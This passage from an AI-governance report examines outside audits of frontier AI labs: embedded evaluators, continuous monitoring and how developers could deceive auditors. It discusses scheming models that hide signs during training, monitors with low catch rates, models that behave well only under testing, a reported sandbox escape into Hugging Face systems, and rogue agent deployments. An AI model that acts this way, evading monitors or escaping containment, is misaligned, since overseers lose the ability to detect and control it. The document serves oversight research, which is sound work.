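The main unsolved problem is deciding which changes are material. A financial auditor can set a sum of money below which errors don't matter, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on an equivalent for AI, such as how much a model's abilities must change before it needs recertification. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because one new sentence in a system prompt can affect every conversation. The threshold must be low enough that certificates lapse when a change matters, but if it is too low, they will lapse so often that readers may start to ignore the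 lapses.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a graded rule. Each piece of evidence would have a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date, and a list of the components it depends on. The response to a change would depend on its size and on how important the changed component was to the evidence:

| Size of the change | To a critical component | To a relevant component | To a peripheral component |
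|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still applies. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone reruns the test, although an existing permission can continue until a deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved. In Srivastava's invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, a major model update invalidates only one of the agent's four evidence records.

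*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI that controls physical machines. If engineers update a component and it still interacts with the rest of the system as agreed, they may need to recheck only that component. If they change the boundary between components, several safety claims may fail together.

Srivastava has not tested the scheme and describes the values in the table as illustrative defaults. Someone also has to decide whether a change counts as a patch, and a company that wants to avoid a retest has a reason to say it does. The scheme doesn't model how small changes add up, so twenty patches to a "relevant" component would trigger no review, even if together they amounted to a major change. Srivastava advises each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

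Instead of repeating a full audit, auditors could compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this as part of keeping a safety case current, along with dated evidence that others can trace back to earlier versions. This takes less work than a new audit, but auditors could miss a series of small declines if they compare each version only with the one before. Comparing it with the last fully audited version as well would help.

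### Checking a model during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that some evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, may disappear before an audit begins.

According to Apollo Research, a scheming model can escape detection at the final checkpoint only if it times its misbehaviour well enough that its developers see nothing obvious, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict how it would act in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training, and further training might remove those signs without removing the tendency to scheme. An auditor who received only the finished model would then find nothing wrong.

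Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. It proposes three kinds of work, which different organisations might do.

Evaluators could test checkpoints from throughout the training run for signs such as power-seeking or good behavior meant only to avoid further training. The company could run the evaluators' tests itself and return the full transcripts, but Apollo Research would prefer that evaluators have direct API access so they could follow up on anything odd.

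Data inspections would cover the training examples, the tasks set for the model, records of its attempts, and the way the company scored its answers. Inspections could show whether training had rewarded scheming, which tests on checkpoints cannot establish. They could also help distinguish one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, from pressure to scheme spread across hundreds of tasks. Because this material is commercially sensitive, a pilot could use an old training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

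A process review would examine what the company noticed during training and how it responded. Suppose developers see alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning.

These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release as tests of the final model often do. But Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and accepts that it might be undetectable throughout. Nobody had yet seen the kind of persistent schemer it has in mind emerge outside experiments, so evaluators had no real case to check their methods against. Nor does anyone know how much corrective training is too much. Apollo Research also intends to carry out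 these assessments itself, so it has a stake in whether they work. Still, tests on intermediate checkpoints need little new access if the company runs them, and they seem worth trying even if the chance of catching something is modest.

### Continuous auditing in accounting and information security

Accountants have more experience with continuous checks. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes continuous auditing, in which auditors use software to assess risks and controls on an ongoing basis, from continuous monitoring, in which managers check their own controls. An AI developer that tracks how often its filters fail is monitoring, and its figures become third-party evidence only if an outside auditor tests them.

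Internal auditors traditionally test controls in cycles, often using samples and perhaps months after the transactions. Software can check every transaction soon after it happens. That should reveal problems earlier, but research on how much it improves audits is fairly limited.

*Technology and internal auditing* (Eulerich, Eulerich and Bonrath) reviews studies that link audit technology to shorter audits, more completed audits and better detection of risks. The review covers continuous auditing along with data analysis and other automation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of continuous auditing.

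*The effect of continuous auditing and role duality on the incidence* (2019) reports an experiment with 188 practising internal auditors. They thought managers were least likely to manipulate earnings when a company both used continuous auditing and kept its auditors' assurance work separate from their consulting work. Either measure made auditors more likely to report manipulation through real business decisions, such as delaying spending to improve this year's profit, but neither had a significant effect on reporting when managers manipulated accounting estimates. The experiment measured auditors' judgments, so it doesn't show that continuous auditing catches more fraud in practice.

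*Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring* (Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler, 2008) reported another experiment, but *The Accounting Review* retracted the article in 2015, so it should not be counted as evidence.

Some information security audits cover a period of months, a middle option between a single check and continuous verification. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a specific date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly 12 months but ranging from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. Companies typically get a Type I report once, as a cheaper first step, and a Type II report every year, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type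 2*.

A Type I audit of an AI developer might find that the company had a well-designed release rule on 1 March. A Type II audit would test whether staff followed it over the next 12 months. This is much better evidence about how the company behaves, but only for those 12 months. The auditor finishes the report after the period ends, and a manager could drop the rule the following day.

Automation has also put pressure on the quality of SOC 2 work. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* reported accountants' concern that software vendors were pushing firms to cut corners by emphasizing speed. The American Institute of CPAs was planning closer support, starting in June, for reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work.

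A more serious case involves Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. Workplace Privacy Report describes a whistleblower investigation which alleged that Delve had generated fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes some of the allegations. If they are true, customers could have held reports covering a full year in which no genuine checks were done.

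### The case for periodic audits

Continuous auditing can be expensive because the auditor needs secure connections to the company's systems, software that keeps working as those systems change, and enough people to investigate the alerts. Srivastava doesn't count a signal as monitored if nobody has time to review it. A company with a limited audit budget may learn more from one thorough examination than from a year of alerts that nobody investigates.

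Periodic audits also give auditors time for slow work. An auditor may need weeks to challenge each step of a safety case, attack a safeguard, or interview the people who approved a release. Software can flag a missing approval, but it is much less useful for judging whether managers took a safety objection seriously.

A new team may also notice things that a permanent team has come to accept, as evaluators embedded in a company risk doing. The Frontier Model Forum lists fresh perspectives as one reason to use outside assessors.

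Monitoring may also cover only what is easy to measure. Eulerich and colleagues note that continuous auditing tools usually flag irregularities against criteria set in advance. Counting how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is much easier than measuring whether staff feel free to oppose a release. Patel describes a similar bias in Common Criteria laboratories, where evaluators test most thoroughly whatever the product's design makes easy to test. The certificate doesn't show customers which requirements received less attention.

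A company can prepare for a periodic audit unless the visit is unannounced, and can change its systems as soon as the auditors leave. Many proposals therefore combine periodic audits with continuous monitoring. Monitoring can show whether the conditions that the last deep audit's findings depended on still hold. The next deep audit can check whether the monitoring works and covers the right things.

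Under Srivastava's default schedule for the most serious risks, for example, software checks for warning signs every day, a person reviews them every week, and someone retests the controls every month. Permission to operate expires after at most 90 days, even if nothing seems to have changed. Part of the budget also goes to random audits outside the normal priorities, because a lack of alerts is not evidence that something is safe if nobody monitors it.

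## What can evaluators working inside a company see and publish?

Deep audits and continuous monitoring depend on information that AI companies don't want to send outside their networks. An embedded assessment avoids this by having evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host evaluators, on very different terms.

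Charnock and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that much of the benefit of working inside a company comes from seeing its real systems. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company would notice one of its AI agents misusing its permissions. The company could build a copy of its internal environment for remote testing, but the evaluator would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly. An evaluator on the premises can test the original and question the people who built it. They can also compare what the company told them with what they see, which gives them some chance of noticing an omission.

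Working on site can also protect the company's secrets. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that a thief could steal, whereas a visitor can use the company's own laptops under supervision. The European Central Bank uses a similar arrangement for bank inspections, giving its inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. Visitors also learn things by accident, from an overheard conversation or from an employee who is more open in the corridor than in a formal interview. That is a drawback for the company but helps an auditor looking for deception.

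### From one evaluator in March to the September pledges

METR ran the first embedded assessment, a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, with only one evaluator. It later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI.

METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI followed in May and was broader than the March pilot. METR didn't need to embed anyone in all four companies to write it. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, with access to their raw chains of thought, and gave it non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission,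 but could not have made it highly robust against countermeasures.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did so.

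METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor relevant enough to insist on. Companies also removed some supporting details without any note in the report, because METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

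The next embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved.

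Being on site helped the investigators question the evidence. They asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was limited. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators could explain a good deal about the records OpenAI provided, but without the infrastructure data they had little means of checking whether those records were complete.

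Tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and these risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

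In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made a similar promise the same month. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

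### What evaluators and researchers asked for

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on 21 September, shortly after these promises. They set out options for each of the seven questions that companies and evaluators have to settle, and recommended an answer to each:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; restrictions on those agents; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
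| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing comparable work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents and material changes, on top of the continuous work |
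| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

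Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. If evaluators ask for something else, the company should provide it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them the reason. A company could still hide a document whose existence the evaluators don't suspect, but evaluators would at least learn something from an open refusal.

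Charnock and colleagues propose giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report its progress. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues envisage that particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if the company's own oversight bodies failed to resolve them.

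The AI Evaluator Forum also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility. Its conditions on ownership and payment, described earlier, matter more when evaluators share an office with the people they assess. An outside tester whose pay depends on a favourable result might soften a report, while an embedded tester with the same incentive could also make many unrecorded choices about what to examine.

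### Testing the company's own claims

A team of six with employee-like access can't read everything, so it has to choose what to investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

OpenAI adopted similar language in the principles it published in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. Developers should also state each claim's scope, assumptions and limits. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in those cases, and whether training rewarded deception or getting around restrictions.

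Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI applies this method to subversion, meaning that a model undermines the measures its developers use to align or control it, or to align or control its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
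3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo Research can look for training tasks that rewarded a model for deceiving its developers. For the second, it can run its own tests on several checkpoints. The third requires records of what models did inside the company, and the fourth requires evidence about whether a monitor would notice if a model were planning something.

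The third claim also relies heavily on the fourth. If, for illustration, a monitor catches 90% of attempts at subversion and has caught none, there have probably been very few. If it catches only 5%, it would have about a 36% chance of missing all of 20 independent attempts (0.95²⁰). A clean record therefore means little until somebody has tested the monitor. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would similarly weaken the second claim.

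With this method, evaluators can refute the second or third claim with a single clear counterexample. Verifying either claim is much harder, because they have to search widely and show that the search would have found a counterexample if there were one. Evaluators also may never examine a risk about which the company has made no claim. For example, Apollo Research could confirm all four claims without learning whether OpenAI protects its model weights from theft.

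### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it wanted to be accountable for decisions based on information it could not publish. The evaluators would see that information and share their conclusions, along with as much of the evidence as possible.

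Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that the team has nearly as much access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is close to the equal access that Charnock and colleagues recommended. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but both have less access and more limited rights to publish.

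On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, appear earlier in this report. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Each of the four has its own subject and access.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they can see | What they can publish |
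|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR: six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Risk assessments, without a company veto but with redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research: six people, four months | The four claims about subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers | Two reports, with redactions and a special rule for what employees say |
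| OpenAI with METR: first phase limited to one training run | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | Independent findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI with Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A few models with chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
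| OpenAI with Goodfire: continuing collaboration | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals | Lessons from the work; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

As part of OpenAI's program, METR will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

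Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused, and will explain how this affected the conclusions.

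The most restrictive term lets Transluce publish results only about released models, although it will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce would therefore have to leave out a worrying result about the internal model, even if the result contained no trade secrets. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management will still hear of the problem.

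Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that process fails, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This fits the escalation process Charnock and colleagues recommended. The pilot lasts six weeks, far short of the continuous assessment they recommended, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader pilot in early 2027.

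Unlike the others, Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers have less reason to treat Goodfire's work as independent verification, though it may well improve OpenAI's safety.

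### Redactions, delays and conversations with staff

Under both companies' terms, the evaluators write their own reports. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That protects METR from the worst outcome, the suppression of a whole report. But a company can still weaken an unwelcome conclusion by removing the evidence that would persuade readers.

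Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also describe the conditions it worked under and the questions it couldn't answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

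These rights matter because a short list of findings can look reassuring even when the evaluators were allowed to see very little. Suppose Apollo Research finds no subversion in internal use, but OpenAI gave it logs from only one department. Unless Apollo Research has the right to tell readers this, the finding would seem to cover the whole company, which is an instance of the abstraction error described earlier. The right helps less when the evaluators don't know that other logs exist.

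OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. Under the principles it published in September, developers would have time to fix problems before a report comes out, which makes sense when the report describes a weakness that an attacker could use. But after a long delay, the public could be reading about a system that the company has already replaced. METR gave the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report one week's notice of the text, for information rather than approval. It published its October 2026 assessment at Anthropic on 5 November, so any delay was short.

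The rule on employee conversations may matter most for detecting deception. Apollo Research cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that managers dropped a test after seeing an alarming result. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo could search the test records it has access to. If those records have no trace of the test, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

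A fair reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken, repeat rumours or misunderstand another team's work, so a public report that relied on one conversation might be unfair to the company. But a dishonest company would presumably also keep any trace of the test out of its records, and the rule gives it a say over the employees' testimony that could expose this. It can't keep the refusal secret, though, which gives it some reason to confirm true facts.

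### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics quickly objected that OpenAI's program fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

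Even Apollo Research, which can talk to staff, may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee hesitate to report something awkward about a manager.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and one of three safety employees OpenAI later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" from which the company was quietly retreating. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as an employee, rather than being hired to do a specific job. Mowshowitz welcomed the program, the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet the promise. He noted that OpenAI presented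 it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of company pledges on outside evaluation, and didn't mention Altman's stronger commitment.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing relevant safety claims.

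By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access in its ordinary sense, though a broader second phase could still do so. Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. A company does have reasons to start with narrower access than Altman promised. Slack contains personal matters and trade secrets from every department, and a small team with a specific question may learn more from a well-chosen set of training records than from the right to browse.

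Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised, but it has critics too. A month before the company announced the details, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses these ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff.

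Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. This objection is strong if METR is supposed to force Anthropic to do anything, but weaker if METR's purpose is to inform the public, since Anthropic would attract attention by expelling evaluators after promising them ongoing access. Nobody knows yet whether the prospect of that attention would deter Anthropic from expelling them.

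### When the evaluators see more than the readers

The first important test of Anthropic's terms came three weeks after the announcement, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the risks from a company's models could grow faster than its safety work can address them.

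METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

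Anthropic had described its redaction right as narrow, but in this case the effect was not narrow, even though the purpose was. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. They could not have done this with some of the smaller redactions in May.

The gaps still matter because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have weighed it differently, but can't assess it without seeing it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which makes the questions about its independence and expertise more important.

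More access gives the public better evidence only if the evaluator can turn it into a sound test and is free to show enough of the result for others to judge it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A test is difficult to repeat when it ran on a private system that has since changed. A second team with the same access could partly address this by examining the redacted evidence and saying whether it agrees. OpenAI's practice of sending Transluce's unredacted findings to a board committee also helps, if the committee has people who can evaluate them.

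According to NPR, METR's report still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Some people called for new regulation in response. The public would have learned much less from Anthropic's products alone.

OpenAI's program had produced less by early December 2026. Transluce was just beginning its six weeks, and Apollo Research's four months would run into the spring of 2027. METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident and an exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring, but it did both under earlier agreements.

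### Where the arrangements fall on the assurance scale

None of these arrangements came with an AI Assurance Level, and most combine features of several. Judged by their published terms, they compare with the AAL table roughly as follows:

- METR's March pilot, which combined AAL-1 length with deeper access, was too narrow in scope for a conclusion about the company.
- The Frontier Risk Report went well beyond AAL-1 in breadth. It still depended heavily on information the companies supplied, and they could leave silently, so it falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.
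- The six-day investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit any level. The investigators worked on site, which AAL-1 does not require, but could not query the model involved, which is basic to AAL-1 testing.
- METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2 for the risks that METR assesses. Its ongoing presence and near-parity with staff also resemble AAL-3.
- Apollo Research and METR have AAL-2 kinds of evidence at OpenAI, such as training records and several checkpoints, but only for selected subjects.
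- Transluce's pilot is nearer AAL-1 in length, with some AAL-2 evidence, such as safety case documents and transcripts from training.
- Goodfire's work on model internals involves the white-box methods of AAL-3, but its purpose is mainly to help OpenAI improve its models.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026. The forecast looks about right for access, since within the year leading companies let outsiders examine training records, internal documents and decisions they had previously kept private. But "feasible" is a modest standard, and none of these projects was a full, company-wide AAL-2 audit. The forecast also depended on investment in standard methods, and in November OpenAI still cited the lack of standards as a reason for its limits.

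According to the same forecast, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if significant investment began soon, which now looks optimistic. An AAL-3 auditor needs white-box access to all of a company's models, an accounting of its compute, and the right to investigate any relevant decision. OpenAI's first phase instead focuses on alignment and safeguards, through separate projects whose boundaries OpenAI has to approve. METR's position at Anthropic could develop into something like AAL-3 if it lasts for years and other auditors join with comparable access. But even employee-like access would not by itself account for all of Anthropic's chips, because a few employees of a large company could hide a project from many of their colleagues.

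## How could a developer mislead its auditors?

A developer could deceive an auditor by exploiting what the auditor takes for granted. Besides hiding a project, it could present the wrong model, alter the model's answers, show only its best results, falsify records or influence what staff say.

| What is false | How it could happen | What the auditor assumes | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
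| The scope | The company leaves a model, training run or deployment off its list | The list is complete | Use of chips, power or money that the declared work can't explain |
| The object | The auditor tests a different model from the one customers get | The two models are the same | Consistent differences between the answers that the auditor and customers receive |
| The answers | The company alters the model's outputs during the audit, for example with an extra filter | The system behaves the same when no auditor is present | Different answers to the same questions from an account the company can't link to the auditor |
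| The selection | The company shows only favourable models or tests | The results are typical of all those the company obtained | A list of planned models and tests, made before anyone knew the results |
| The records | Someone alters or deletes logs or documents | The records are as their authors first wrote them | Copies held elsewhere, or other logs that disagree |
| The people | Managers coach staff or discourage them from talking | Staff speak freely and from their own knowledge | Private accounts from staff the company didn't choose, or messages from the time |

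An audit can be limited without being deceptive. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. If a company openly refuses to let auditors see its internal models and the auditors report the refusal, it has limited what readers learn but hasn't misled them.

Selective reporting is especially difficult for auditors because every document they see can be genuine. A company that tested 20 versions and reported only the best may never have to lie if nobody asks how many it tried, whereas a company that hides a model will probably have to lie eventually, since auditors ask managers to confirm in writing that the list of models is complete.

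### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's deception is unusually well documented because the company pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They concluded they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough customers would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the emissions test.

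Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, using published driving patterns. Volkswagen's software recognised those patterns. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' notice, which listed steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

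In the table's terms, the answers were false. The regulators tested the right car and measured it correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same reassuring result.

In a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation and published in March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Some Volkswagen cars emitted far more there than on the dynamometer. The researchers didn't need to know about the software, because ordinary driving didn't match the patterns it checked for.

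But the study didn't show why the results differed. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for over 18 months, and its employees responded with data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical faults. In 2014 engineers improved the software's ability to recognise a test by having it use the angle of the steering wheel. The company installed the new version through an update and told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. Employees also destroyed documents.

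Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. American regulators had already told carmakers in September 2015 that they were adding tests designed to find software that cheats emissions tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars in use, with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it.

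An AI developer could do something similar more easily, because it could recognise an auditor directly by their account or by the wording of a well-known test. The evidence would also be easier to remove. Volkswagen's customers kept their cars, so anyone could borrow one and measure it, but an AI company that runs its model on its own servers could delete a special rule for auditors within minutes.

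### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

The public evidence about Meta's Llama 4 is much less conclusive. Meta released the model in April 2025 and advertised its score on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A version of Llama 4 called Maverick scored 1417 and took second place.

Meta earned that score with a different version from the one it released. As The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported, researchers found in the small print that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked around 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

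Meta clearly used a specially tuned model and benefited from its score, but it is much less clear that Meta meant to deceive anyone. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and its head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The Verge concluded that the submission didn't explicitly break LMArena's rules, although LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

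Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. But LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand. Fortune (2026) states that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. None of this establishes what the people who submitted the model expected readers to believe.

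The leaderboard also let companies test several variants of a model privately, see all the scores, and publish only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for images.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are equally good. If a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true level.

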